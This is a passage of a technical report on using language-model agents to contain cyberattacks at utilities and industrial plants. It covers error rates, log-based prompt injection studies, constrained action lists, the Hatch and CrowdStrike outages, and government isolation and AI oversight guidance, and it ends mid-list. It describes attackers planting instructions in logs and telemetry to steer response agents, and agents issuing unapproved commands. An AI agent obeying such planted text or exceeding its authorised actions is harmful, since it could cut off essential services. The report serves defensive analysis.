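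Adding a simulation of the process would help with pressure and temperature, provided that engineers supply the pipe lengths, valve speeds and pump curves. BALLAST, the scheme that moves network addresses around, already predicts tank levels this way. Wear is harder to simulate because it depends on each pump's history. A simulation built from the manufacturer's data would not show that a bearing is nearly worn out, although the maintenance engineer may already have heard the signs.

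### Invented facts, lost context and variable output

Language models sometimes state things that are not in the evidence. For the five-server version, Gao and colleagues tested their model's labels for attack tactics on incidents from the same four public log collections. When it reported "discovery", meaning that the intruder was exploring the network, it was right only a third of the time. It did much better on tactics that were common in its training data. They also generated 150 response actions, and another AI tool judged that 22 of them advanced the recovery less than the correct action would have. The first check catches some invented facts, such as a nonexistent file named in a command, but it doesn't catch a false claim that a real server is compromised.

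The model can also lose context as an incident goes on. New findings crowd out old ones, and it may contradict its own earlier plan. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the weaknesses that arise inside an agent, without any attacker. Both systems pass a short record of the recovery from step to step, which helps only if the record includes the facts that later steps need. Suppose the duty engineer mentions at 2:05 that the vendor is working on the pump, and the summary at 2:40 leaves it out. The agent may then disconnect the vendor in the middle of the test. Such a fact belongs in a field that the permission check reads directly, such as the work order.

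The 20 guesses in the novice scenario varied even though the evidence was the same each time, and only nine of the revised guesses included the web-server exploit. Asking several times and keeping the answers that recur reduces this variation, but it takes longer and also keeps any mistake that recurs.

Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026), in *PocketAgents*, found that models differed even in whether they produced a usable answer. They ran 18 trials of an attack modelled on DarkSide, the group that hit Colonial Pipeline, in a small emulated office network. A model had to study the traffic and file a report in a fixed format before the software would block anything. GPT-5.2 contained all six of its attacks, Claude 3.5 Haiku five of six, and GPT-4o mini two of six. In its one failed trial, Claude filed eight well-formed interim reports but omitted the final one.

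### Hostile text in the logs

Logs record the names and requests that outsiders send, so an attacker can use them to plant instructions for a response agent to read. Xu and colleagues describe the underlying weakness as a failure to separate instructions from data. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) therefore argues that any system of this kind should treat its logs as untrusted input.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises research in which misleading telemetry led agents that manage IT systems to compromise those systems. Filtering the telemetry based on its known structure blocked the attacks without harming normal operation.

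Simpler defences have done less well. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested manipulated logs on GPT-4o mini. With no protection, the manipulation succeeded in 26.6% of cases on average. Marking the log fields as untrusted data lowered this to 17.3%, and also removing suspicious text lowered it to 13.2%. Marking the fields and restricting the model to a few fixed answers lowered it to 11.8%. The logs were synthetic and the model is old; newer models may resist better. In *LogJack* (2026), attacks through cloud logs succeeded in 86% of attempts against the weakest model and in none of 160 against the strongest. Scanning the logs for hostile text failed in that study, but checking the model's commands afterwards stopped some attacks.

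Restricting the model's answers doesn't rule out a harmful one, because "no action required" is usually allowed. Pandey and Bhujang also found that summaries were easier to manipulate than simple labels. This weakens human approval, because an engineer who is woken at night and reads only the model's summary may make the decision the intruder wants. The approval screen should show the original records and where each came from, preferably with a reading from a source the intruder can't write to. The KTH agent has an unexpected advantage because an attacker can't hide an instruction in a packet count, although they can distort the count.

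### Any command or a fixed list

The execution agent in the twin-based system may write any command. The twin rejects commands that don't work, but it doesn't check whether anyone approved them. If the agent decided to wipe and reinstall the SCADA server, and the copied server came back up, the plan could pass. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 papers and found this gap across the field. The agents can act, but researchers have not yet limited their authority or made their behaviour auditable.

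*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) gives the model much less freedom. The model can choose to block an address, stop a process, quarantine or delete a file, disable a user, or run a prepared script. It supplies the target, such as the address, but never writes the command. Other software checks that the action is on the list and the target has the right format, builds the command from a template, and scans that command for dangerous patterns.

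The researchers fed the system 54 alerts from three simulated attacks, and the model proposed 41 actions. Thirty-six correctly blocked the attacker's address. One was meant to stop a process but named the wrong target, and the format check would have rejected it. In the other four, the attacker was using a stolen account, and the model proposed blocking an address instead of disabling the account. The system was set to require manual approval, so none of the 41 ran.

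Koutidis and colleagues count those four as contained because blocking an address is on the list. That seems too generous, because a format check can confirm that something is an address but not whose address it is. At the invented utility, the same check would accept the SCADA server's address. A fixed list for OT therefore has to name permitted targets as well as actions, and its prepared scripts need the same review as any playbook.

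A strict list can also let an attack continue. In five of the 18 *PocketAgents* trials, the software blocked nothing, four times because the model's final report was missing. Rejecting unusable output was the right decision, but in all five trials the attacker went on to infect seven machines and take four files. When the system did act, the block came 26 to 76 seconds after the model received its first prompt, and the attacker took nothing. Every trial contained an attack, so Barbieri and colleagues can't say how often their agents would block harmless traffic.

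An agent that chooses its own commands can rebuild a server or repair a configuration that nobody foresaw, which a design limited to a short list of actions can't. The list is still better for containment in OT, partly because it is faster. The system that tests each command needs more than an hour, while the designs with a list respond in about a minute without testing anything. A utility with six permitted actions can also test them all before any intruder arrives, first on a copy of the network and then on the real one on a quiet day, but it can't test commands that a model has yet to write. Once the block is in place, an agent with free choice of commands could work on the office computers behind it, with a person approving each step.

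### No test found across IT and OT

A search for work from the past twelve months found no published test in which a language-model agent contained an attack across IT and OT together. Koutidis and colleagues designed their software to collect logs from PLCs and SCADA systems, but tested it on ordinary computers and web traffic and describe its use in OT as future work. All three versions of Gao's systems dealt only with IT.

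The closest match is the digital twin in *A Digital Twin to Improve Cyber-Social Impact* (Barletta, Caivano and colleagues, 2026). It joins an emulated network to a simulated industrial process with its controllers, and it runs on a modest workstation. A small language model analyses each simulated attack, rates its severity and drafts a report for an analyst, but it does not carry out containment. The design gives the analyst the final say, but the researchers present this as a principle and did not test it.

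Researchers could therefore build a combined test from existing work. They could let an agent choose actions from a fixed list in a twin like Barletta's, record the tank level during every action, and include long periods without attacks. No published experiment yet contradicts the official advice against using language models for safety decisions in OT.

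## Automatic actions that caused outages: the Hatch reactor in 2008 and CrowdStrike in 2024

There is no published test of containment across IT and OT, so the best evidence of how an automatic action can interrupt an essential service comes from accidents. In March 2008 a software update on a business computer led to the automatic shutdown of a nuclear reactor in Georgia. In July 2024 a faulty file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed more than eight million Windows computers.

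The two accidents show how an error can spread through connections and updates, and how hard it can be to undo. A response agent would depend on the same kinds of connections and updates. The accidents can't show how often such an agent would choose the wrong action, because neither involved an intruder or a containment decision by a response agent.

### A restart on the business network

Unit 2 of the Hatch nuclear plant was running at full power on 7 March 2008. Krebs (2008), in *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown*, reported that an engineer from Southern Company, which managed the plant's technology, installed an update on a computer on the business network. The computer monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's main control systems, and the update was meant to synchronise data between the two. Restarting the computer also reset the data on the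 control system.

Accounts differ on what happened next. Krebs, paraphrasing a filing with the regulator, writes that the safety systems mistook the missing data for a drop in the water that cools the fuel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008), which includes the plant's report from the afternoon of the shutdown, describes a real drop. The plant had lost its feedwater, the water that pumps send into the reactor to replace what leaves as steam. The cause was still under investigation at the time.

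Both accounts could be right if the missing data caused the ordinary control system to cut off the feedwater. This is an inference, because the first report gives no cause and Krebs doesn't mention feedwater. If it is right, the ordinary controls had false information, but the safety system measured the water level correctly.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives the levels relative to the zero mark of the reactor's gauge:

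| Water level | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 inches above zero | The safety system shut the reactor down by inserting all the control rods |
| 35 inches below | Two backup systems started and began to restore the level |
| About 60 inches below | Lowest level reached |
| About 150 inches below | Top of the fuel, still under some 90 inches of water at the lowest point |

The flow from one of the backup systems oscillated until the operators switched that system to manual control. Everything else worked as intended. The reactor was offline for 48 hours.

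A person could hardly have made this decision in time. Nuclear Regulatory Commission records of a 1988 event at the same reactor show that the feedwater pumps stopped about four seconds after a low-pressure alarm, and the reactor shut down about eight seconds later. It makes sense for the safety system to act on the water level alone, whatever the cause, because uncovered fuel could do vastly more harm than the loss of some electricity from a needless shutdown.

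Containment rarely has as good a default as a reactor shutdown. Inserting the control rods puts the reactor into a state that engineers have studied in detail, whereas isolating a SCADA server leaves the plant in whatever state it was in, with the operators unable to see it.

Hatch also shows that restarting a seemingly unimportant computer can be risky. The KTH agent restarts supervisory hosts to remove intruders, and its training gave each of these restarts the same small penalty. An asset list might well have described the Hatch computer as "monitoring only", and an agent using that list would have treated it as safe to restart. A Southern Company spokeswoman told Krebs that the company's technicians knew some business and control computers could communicate in both directions. But the engineer who installed the update didn't know that a restart on one side would force a reset on the other.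 The company had found the connection while looking for security weaknesses but had not yet fixed it. Afterwards, its engineers physically removed all network connections between the affected servers.

### One file and eight million computers

CrowdStrike's Falcon is an EDR product with a sensor that runs on each protected computer. New versions of the sensor go through long testing, including Microsoft's certification for Windows. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends small files of detection rules so that sensors can recognise new attack methods quickly. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed computers running the sensor.

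CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule whose definition listed 21 fields, while the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. A new version of the sensor introduced this type in February 2024 to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The mismatch did no harm for five months because every rule of this type had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the sensor never read the missing value. One of the rules in the July file required a particular value there. When the sensor tried to read that field, it went past the end of its list into invalid memory, and Windows crashed.

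Several checks could have caught the mismatch earlier:

| Check | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|
| Building the sensor | Nothing compared the number of fields with the number of values |
| Twelve automated test cases | All had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Stress test | It used a rule that matched any value |
| Earlier rule files sent to customers | They also had wildcards there |
| Content Validator, the program that checks each rule file | It assumed the sensor would supply 21 values |
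| Microsoft's certification | It tested the sensor with the rule files that existed at the time |

Part of CrowdStrike's sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. A memory error there crashes the whole computer, whereas one in an ordinary program usually crashes only that program. This part of the sensor loads early during startup to catch malware that runs before ordinary programs do.

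Early loading made recovery difficult, because a restarted computer loaded the same faulty file and could crash again before it downloaded the corrected one. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* describes more than 8 million Windows systems in such loops, while Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024) puts the number at over 8.5 million. Somebody has to start each of these computers in a recovery mode and delete the bad file, which may also require the key to an encrypted disk. This is tedious in an office with 300 computers and much worse if the computers are at unstaffed sites.

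The outage affected airlines, banks and healthcare services, among others, according to Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages*. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that customers restored many machines within hours. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the number of Windows sensors online was more than 97% of its pre-update level on 24 July and about 99% on 29 July. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the recovery was almost complete after ten days. These percentages include sensors that never crashed, so they don't show how long a typical affected computer was out of use.

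### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike corrected the software fault quickly. On 25 July it added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list, and on 27 July it began checking the number of fields whenever it builds a sensor. It also added tests that use a specific value in every field, and now tests every new rule before release.

These corrections address the fault that crashed each computer. The outage was so large because CrowdStrike had not released the rules in stages, which the last of the six findings in its analysis says it should have done. CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a small trial group first and then to successively larger groups. At each stage it waits and examines data from the computers before continuing, and it can withdraw a rule that causes problems.

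Customers can also choose where and when they receive rule files. A water utility could install them immediately on office computers and a few days later on the SCADA server and operator displays. The delay would leave the control room less protected against new attacks, but faulty rules would affect the office computers first. This is probably a good trade for a small utility, provided the SCADA server isn't directly reachable from the office.

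Taking security software out of the kernel would limit the damage further, since a similar error would then stop the sensor but leave the computer running. This depends largely on Microsoft, because Windows has to offer security software another way to do the same work. In August 2024 CrowdStrike committed to working with Microsoft on this, but wrote that significant work remained before a robust security product could work without any kernel driver.

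CrowdStrike wrote the analysis of its own failure. It hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code, but this is reassuring only to the extent that customers can see the findings. Customers can verify one of the changes themselves by delaying a rule file for one group of computers and checking that it doesn't arrive early.

### Two hundred mistakes at once

A response agent could cause a similar outage without crashing if a faulty rule made it carry out the same wrong containment everywhere. Suppose, for illustration, that a company runs 200 pumping stations and each wrongful containment stops a station's pump. Each station's tank holds enough water for twelve hours. The company has ten repair crews, and each crew needs two hours to restore a station, including the drive.

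In the first case, the stations' errors are independent. Each station has a 0.5% chance of a wrongful containment on any given day, for a local reason such as a contractor's new laptop. In the second case, all the stations share one faulty rule, which on average causes a wrongful containment one day in 200, at every station on the same day.

| | Independent errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
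| Average wrongful containments per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that more than ten stations stop on the same day | Less than 1 in 100 million | 1 in 200 |
| Stations that run dry on a bad day | None, if ten or fewer stop | 140 |
| Time until the last station is restored | Two hours | 40 hours |

In the shared case, ten crews restore ten stations every two hours, so they reach only 60 before the tanks run dry. But the average number of mistakes is the same, and so is the share of containments that respond to a real attack. A customer therefore can't use Microsoft's 99% precision figure for Defender to predict which case to expect. A buyer should also ask what the largest number of wrong isolations on a single day has been, and how many customers they affected.

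Most organisations fall somewhere between the two columns. Their sites may have different equipment but share a rule, an asset list or a directory service. A common event, such as a Windows update that every station installs on the same night, can also trigger the same mistake everywhere.

Devices with different jobs can fail together if they share a network. Nuclear Engineering International recounts that in August 2006, excess network traffic at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant disabled the controllers of both the reactor's recirculation pumps and a water-treatment unit. Operators had to shut Unit 3 down by hand, even though nobody was attacking the plant. A response agent that scanned every controller for signs of an intruder could create the same kind of load.

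Using different security products at different sites would reduce the shared risk, but few small utilities could maintain several. A cheaper option is to keep one operator display that runs a different product, or a product with no automatic response. The July file crashed only computers with CrowdStrike's sensor, so a backup display without it would have kept working.

### Provoking the defence

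An attacker can also cause a wrongful containment on purpose. The attacker finds out which signals trigger a response, then imitates them so that they point to an important machine or account. An intruder who has no access to a pump, and perhaps no idea how it works, may still be able to make the software cut off something the pump needs.

Some ways for an attacker to misuse an automatic response are very simple. Repeated wrong passwords can cause a directory service to lock out an account's real owner, and traffic with a forged source address can cause a firewall to block the machine that really has that address. If a language model reads the logs, an attacker can also misuse the response by putting hostile text in them. SANS described the same problem when it warned that an attacker might turn Defender's response against a company's own accounts.

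At the Monterrey water utility, the attacker's automated password guesses failed to open the OT gateway. But if a rule had isolated any gateway under a password attack, the failed guesses would have cut the connection between the utility's control systems and its office. Whether that was acceptable would have depended on what used the gateway.

An attacker who provokes containment also undermines the earlier calculation of when to act, which assumed that containment helps whenever an attack is real. In this case the attack is real, but the containment does the damage.

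In that calculation, containment averted a loss of $2 million. A mistake cost $1.5 million if the software cut the SCADA server off from every PLC, and $40,000 if it closed the vendor's connection. Suppose now that the software is 90% sure of an attack. If none of the attacks are provocations, cutting off the SCADA server saves, on average,

0.9 × $2 million − 0.1 × $1.5 million = $1.65 million

If half of the attacks are provocations, and containment does as much harm in these as it does in a false alarm, the saving falls to

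0.9 × (0.5 × $2 million − 0.5 × $1.5 million) − 0.1 × $1.5 million = $75,000

The saving from closing the vendor's connection also falls, but only from about $1.8 million to $878,000. Like the earlier figures, these are illustrative.

The share of provocations also depends on which actions the utility has pre-authorised. An attacker who wants to interrupt the water supply has a strong reason to trigger a rule that cuts off the SCADA server, but little reason to trigger one that mainly requires a vendor to make a phone call. Better intruder detection doesn't solve this, because an intruder really is present when the rule is triggered. The most reliable protection is to keep disruptive actions off the pre-authorised list, so that attackers have no reason to provoke a response.

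### Safeguards against a widespread mistake

Releasing rules in stages works best against errors that appear immediately. CrowdStrike's file crashed a computer the next time Windows reported the relevant kind of activity, so a trial on a few dozen machines would almost certainly have revealed the fault. Errors with rare triggers are harder to catch. If a rule goes wrong only during an event that occurs at 1% of stations each day, a one-day trial at two stations has a 2% chance of revealing the error. A week-long trial at 20 stations raises the chance to about 75%, but leaves the other 180 stations without the new rule for that week.

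A staged release also can't reveal a fault that only a later change triggers. The sensor with the missing value had been on customers' computers since February without causing trouble. This is a good reason to release every change in stages, even one that looks like mere data, as the July file did.

A limit on simultaneous actions protects against faults that the trial misses. Suppose the company with 200 stations allows at most five automatic containments a day, and a person has to approve any more. Independent errors would trigger a sixth containment in one day only about once in five years, so a sixth is strong evidence of a common cause, which could be a faulty rule or a large attack. If the rule is faulty, the limit keeps 195 stations running, and the ten crews can restore the other five in two hours. If every station is under attack, the limit leaves 195 of them unprotected until a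 person approves more containments.

A single program would have to count the actions, as with the vendor playbook's cap of one action per station. An agent that can't reach this program should probably send an alert and take no action. A limit can only restrict programmed responses, so it would not have helped with the CrowdStrike crash, which wasn't one.

Independent confirmation means checking the evidence against a source that would show a different result if the first one were wrong. CrowdStrike's Content Validator didn't do this, because it checked the July file only against the definition with 21 fields, while the sensor's code supplied just 20 values. Running the file on an actual sensor would have been an independent check. Similarly, two detection rules that use the same outdated asset list don't confirm each other, however different their alerts look. A gauge on the tank, which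 an intruder on the network can't alter, would better confirm that something is wrong with the water. But someone may have to go and read it, so this check suits disruptive actions that can wait and is too slow for a firewall block.

Automatic expiry is the most effective safeguard in the 200-station example. If every containment ends after four hours and the pumps then restart automatically, all the tanks still have eight hours of water left, even if no crews go out. However, if the faulty rule is still in place, it may trigger again as soon as the containment ends, and three containments in a row would empty the tanks. The software should therefore need a person's approval to repeat a containment. Expiry wouldn't help a computer that crashes every time it starts, because the computer can't release itself.

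A local override lets people at the site undo an action without using the software that took it. The operators at Hatch had one when they took manual control of the oscillating backup system. A pumping station could have a locked physical switch that restores the link to the tank's level sensor. An intruder on the network couldn't operate the switch, and the crew wouldn't need a password from a server that might be offline. The crew should still phone the control room first, because the containment may have been right.

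A switch also saves repair time but not driving time. If it cut each visit from two hours to one, the ten crews would reach 120 stations before the tanks ran dry, and 80 would still lose their water.

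## What governments ask for: prepared isolation and human oversight

Several governments now ask operators to prepare to disconnect all their vital OT from every other network and run it in isolation for months. They also advise operators to keep a person involved in decisions when AI controls OT. Nearly all of this is advice, and each utility decides which isolation steps software may start without human approval.

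### Three months without outside connections

The target comes from *CI Fortify* (2025) ("CI" means critical infrastructure), published by the Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency that includes the Australian Cyber Security Centre. The directorate wants operators to be able to isolate vital OT, and the systems it depends on, from the internet and all other networks for three months while critical services continue. It also wants operators to be able to rebuild these systems completely and quickly.

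"Vital" covers only what a critical service can't run without. At the hypothetical water utility, that means the pumps, the PLCs, the radio links and the SCADA server, but not billing. The directorate accepts that less important services may degrade for a while.

It gives no reason for the three-month period. It addresses a crisis or war in which foreign state hackers might use access they gained long before. The utility's four-hour block on its vendor responds to signals about one login, whereas an operator might begin a three-month isolation because of the news, without any alarm on its own network.

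Isolation doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, and malicious software can activate after the connections are cut. The directorate therefore also asks operators to prepare for rebuilding by keeping offline, tested copies of firmware and configurations, and storing spare equipment where staff can reach it quickly. The operators of the smaller Polish heat and power plant used such backups to help restart their turbine.

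CISA started its own initiative under the same name in May 2026. On 28 July, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on isolation with the Australian agency, the FBI and international partners.

### The six steps, applied to the water utility

The joint guidance is a further part of the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify*, with the subtitle *Advice for isolating vital systems*. It sets out six steps. For the invented utility they might look like this, with illustrative figures:

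1. Identify the vital systems. The utility lists four PLCs, their radio links, the SCADA server and one of the two operator displays.
2. Identify critical customers and set a target for them. The town normally uses 4 million litres of water a day. The utility decides that 3 million would supply the hospital and every home.
3. Group systems by how critical and how exposed they are. The remote-access server is far more exposed than the SCADA server, so the two belong in different zones.
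4. Map every connection to the vital systems, including the vendor's emergency access and any mobile or satellite link. For each one, the utility records the owner, the data it carries and how long the plant can do without it.
5. Build the isolation points, and remove whatever would stop the plant from running once somebody uses them.
6. Write a plan, test it, and keep a copy on paper.

The fifth step is the most expensive. The agencies distinguish physical separation, where OT shares no switches, routers or computers with other networks, from isolation, the ability to keep operating once disconnected. A control room with its own switches and cables can still stop working when disconnected if its displays check passwords on an office server. The agencies also list shared storage, backup services, security certificates and time sources as dependencies of this kind.

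Some of these problems appear only after weeks of isolation. For example, the certificate that the SCADA server uses to recognise a display might expire in the sixth week, when the office system that issues new ones is unreachable. An hour's test would reveal the missing password server but not the expiring certificate. Similarly, a clock that drifts by a second a day would be a minute and a half out after three months, enough to put logs in the wrong order. A small utility can't rehearse for three months, but it can list expiry dates in an afternoon.

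The agencies also recommend that operators test all vital systems together. If the utility isolates only one pumping station, that station may get the time from another station still connected to the outside, and so pass a test that it would fail in a real isolation.

Complete physical isolation isn't always possible. A utility with scattered stations may depend on a telephone company's lines to reach them. The agencies tell operators to treat such lines as hostile and to encrypt the traffic with a dedicated device rather than rely on encryption built into the OT equipment. Where this isn't enough, they want a stronger boundary and the ability to rebuild quickly.

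### Why a firewall rule is a weak form of isolation

Most of the containment actions in the earlier examples are firewall rules or similar controls. The agencies call such administrative controls "minimally effective" for separating vital systems from others, and accept them only as an interim measure. They can still suit automatic blocks like the vendor block, which only has to stop one session for four hours. A three-month isolation has to hold against a government's hackers, who may get control of the firewall and delete the rule.

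Software that manages the network makes this worse. The agencies warn that an adversary may exploit the layer between the operator's written policy and the configuration of each device. A program that can close every boundary at a utility can usually open them too, so an attacker who takes over the program can do both.

Operators therefore have to keep checking that the isolation works. The agencies suggest inspecting routing tables and regularly trying to reach one side from the other. If an attempt succeeds, somebody has reopened a path. Software can run this check around the clock without any power to change the plant, which makes it one of the safest uses of automation in the procedure.

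Isolation also creates new risks. Computers fall behind on security updates, and outside specialists see less of what is happening. Staff carry files in on memory sticks, which may be infected, and the computer that scans the sticks may be out of date. A one-way gateway can keep some data flowing out to the office, but a badly deployed one can break the transfer by dropping replies that the computers at each end expect.

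During the isolation, staff also have to take over tasks that were automated. If the plant's system normally orders chlorine from a supplier, someone has to phone in the order. In a national crisis, other utilities will be phoning the same supplier, so the agencies advise operators to check beforehand whether their contracts give them priority.

### Stages and triggers

An operator can isolate its systems gradually. The agencies illustrate this with a fictional electricity company that goes through five stages. The first column below follows their example, and the other two apply it to the water utility.

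| Stage | What the water utility would lose | Who or what could judge the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop remote workers' access to OT | The vendor's diagnosis of pumps, the engineer's check from home | Software, from signals such as a stolen password |
| 2. Stop access to OT from other computers on the premises | Office staff's logins to control-room systems | Software, if nobody needs these logins to run the plant |
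| 3. Cut all connections between OT and other networks | Daily records for the office, automatic chemical orders | The operator on duty, or software after a full test of the cut |
| 4. Cut less important links to other organisations' OT | Reservoir levels from a neighbouring utility | A manager, after a call to the neighbour |
| 5. Isolate the vital systems completely | Every remaining outside link | A manager |

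The agencies want operators to define each stage's trigger in advance and tie it to the incident response plan. They don't specify whether a person or a program should apply the trigger, so the guidance neither permits nor forbids automatic isolation.

They seem to have had people in mind, though. They describe operators who remove access step by step as the general threat gets worse, and software on the utility's network can't measure that threat. NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, lists an advisory of 19 August 2026 about an active threat to Siemens S7 PLCs. A utility with such controllers could reasonably use an advisory like this to trigger the first stage, but somebody has to read it and know which controllers are in the pumping stations.

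The last stage is also hard to automate because, if isolation means pulling out a cable, a person has to do it. The utility could install a switch that software operates remotely, but the switch would need its own connection, which the utility would also have to protect.

### Who may give the order

The joint guidance does not say which role decides on isolation. This gap matters because a plan with excellent triggers can still fail while people look for someone senior enough to act. Strand, a practitioner, told the news and recruitment site ClearanceJobs that the decision moves up level by level until it reaches a director or chief executive, and the intruder uses the delay. Strand wants plans to name the people who can make the hard decisions and give them "political cover".

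Colonial Pipeline's stop-work authority provided both, but with no limits on scope. The graduated plan allows a more careful division of authority. At the water utility, the control-room operator could start the first three stages alone, and the operations manager or a named deputy could start the other two. The plan should state that nobody will face discipline for isolating in good faith, because an operator who expects trouble over a mistaken isolation will phone the manager first, even if the plan permits acting alone.

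A named person should also be responsible for ending the isolation, preferably someone other than the operator who cut the connection. That operator knows why the connection seemed dangerous, but deciding that it is safe again requires evidence from the people who cleaned the systems on the other side.

### What the agencies advise about AI

The joint principles on AI in OT, which CISA and its partners published in December 2025, are stricter about AI than the isolation guidance is about automation. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop, both for safety and because an AI system may respond too slowly for equipment with strict timing.

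The agencies also want operators to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true ones. The water utility's three login signals turned out to be much weaker than they looked when compared this way. The agencies worry that false alarms distract operators and may lead them to make further mistakes. A buyer should ask how many false alarms to expect per year at its own site.

Any process that depends on AI should be able to fall back on ordinary automation or manual work. For containment, the fallbacks could be a fixed playbook that blocks the vendor's connection and a button that lets an operator do the same. The agencies also suggest setting thresholds for when to fall back. For example, a utility might switch off its response agent and return to the playbook if an engineer has had to reverse two of the agent's actions in a month.

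The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The three-month isolation depends on the same skills, so a utility that lets them lapse will find isolation harder.

The agencies warn in unusually strong terms that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because the models can invent plausible but false information. Safety here means physical safety. Suspending a vendor's account is not normally a safety decision, so a language model could choose it from a fixed list without going against this advice. But isolating the SCADA server while a tank is filling may well be a safety decision.

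Contributors to the document included BP, some Australian infrastructure operators and five vendors of network or security products, one of which was Nozomi Networks, the maker of Arc. The advice on human approval goes against the interests of companies that sell autonomous response, so there is little sign that the vendors softened it.

### Data out, commands in

The agencies prefer designs in which OT pushes data out to an AI system. Giving the system standing access into OT instead would create a permanent path that an intruder could use. Pushing data out hardly limits detection, because the passive sensor and the historian can send copies of their records to the buffer network, where the correlation software can read them.

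For containment it creates a difficulty, because an agent that only receives data can't give orders inside OT. It could still disable accounts or close the firewall in the buffer network. If the utility also wants it to request an action on the OT side, it could arrange the exchange like this:

1. A program in the control room sends readings and alerts to the buffer network.
2. The agent reads them and leaves a request there, such as "close the vendor's connection".
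3. The control-room program collects the request. It compares the request with the signed list of permitted actions and checks the state of the plant.
4. If everything matches, the control-room program closes the connection. Otherwise it shows the request to the operator.

The agent never opens a connection into OT. An intruder who takes over the agent can still request any action on the pre-authorised list, so the list should contain only actions that do little harm when an attacker triggers them.

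The same document mentions autonomous defence at levels 4 and 5 in a single phrase, within a description of business systems, and gives no definition or conditions. A vendor could quote this as official approval for a response agent, but a few pages later the document advises limiting active control without a human in the loop. The two passages are compatible if the agent sits among the business systems and acts mainly there, but they conflict if it sends commands to PLCs by itself.

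### Is closing a firewall active control of OT?

Closing the firewall between the office and the control room is the hard case between these two. It changes no PLC program and moves no valve, yet it can affect both. The agencies don't define "active control", but they contrast passive AI systems, whose recommendations people can review, with active ones that directly influence control, such as AI that updates control logic.

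Read narrowly, the advice therefore doesn't cover a firewall block, because a block changes network traffic and not the control logic. A broad reading would cover blocking any traffic that the process needs. The broad reading seems better, because a stopped pump has the same effect on the water supply whichever device caused it to stop.

A workable test is whether any controller or operator would lose something needed to run the process. At the water utility, the same firewall gives different answers:

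- The software ends the vendor's session on an ordinary night. No controller loses a reading and the operators keep their displays, so this isn't active control.
- The software blocks the remote-access server during the months when the tank-level reading passes through it. The pump's PLC loses the reading, so this is active control, even though the command to the firewall is identical.
- The software cuts the whole boundary while the operators' passwords are still on an office server. At the next login the operators lose their means of control, so this counts too.

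The answer can change whenever a contractor reroutes a cable, which is another reason to check the plant's state before the vendor block. If an engineer has shown that the process doesn't depend on a connection, the utility can authorise software to close it and stay within the advice. The agencies wrote "limit", which leaves room for a few well-tested exceptions like this. A person should approve closing any other connection.

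### The pull towards faster agents

Some official policy also encourages automation. In December 2025, the same month as the joint principles, NIST and MITRE (a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government) announced a centre for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberthreats. The centre is meant to develop AI agents that detect and remedy attacks very quickly.

The reason is the shortage of time that the Booz Allen tests also suggested. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at a NIST workshop warned that automated attacks may unfold faster than people can respond. NIST plans to revise its general incident-response guide partly for this reason.

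Speed and human approval conflict less if the centre concentrates on actions that are quick and easy to reverse. But "remediation" is broader than containment and can include reinstalling a server or changing a configuration, where a fast mistake is much harder to undo. The centre could be most useful by running the missing test of a response agent across IT and OT, since a public body has less reason than a vendor to hide a bad result.

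### Guidance on "super intelligence" and the authority to stop an agent

In October 2026 three US agencies published a document with a title that sounds more dramatic than its contents. This is because an executive order requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*).

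NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers AI agents that exceed their instructions during training or testing, not agents that defend water utilities. But the agencies say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy highly capable agents, and a response agent built on a strong language model could count as highly capable.

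The agencies recommend a control policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, and infrastructure that enforces the policy automatically. They also say developers should be able to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity rapidly. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a summary by lawyers, adds that the recommended response includes automatically shutting down the affected activity and pausing similar agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the shutdown policies should also cover cases where a monitor fails or someone tampers with it.

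Software may stop an agent by itself, but developers should begin or resume a run only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk.

This arrangement permits the containment of an AI agent, and nobody should cite it as permission for such an agent to contain a plant. Applying it unchanged to a pumping station would be wrong because stopping a training run wastes some computing time, while stopping a pump can leave a town without water.

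It does suit the response agent itself. If the software that watches the agent fails at 2:30, the utility can stop the agent automatically and fall back on the fixed playbook. The agent's existing blocks will then expire only if the firewall itself enforces their time limits, as when the playbook computer crashes.

Stopping an agent that an intruder has taken over may take more than one step. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports a warning from the NIST workshop that isolating a single host may not be enough, because agents can reach many tools and services. An agent at the water utility might hold passwords for the EDR console, the firewall and the directory service. The operator would have to revoke all three from a console that the agent can't use.

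The agencies' definition of a control incident also helps to sort mistakes. It covers significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take and that break the operator's policies or controls. Suppose a response agent isolates the SCADA server, and there are three possible explanations:

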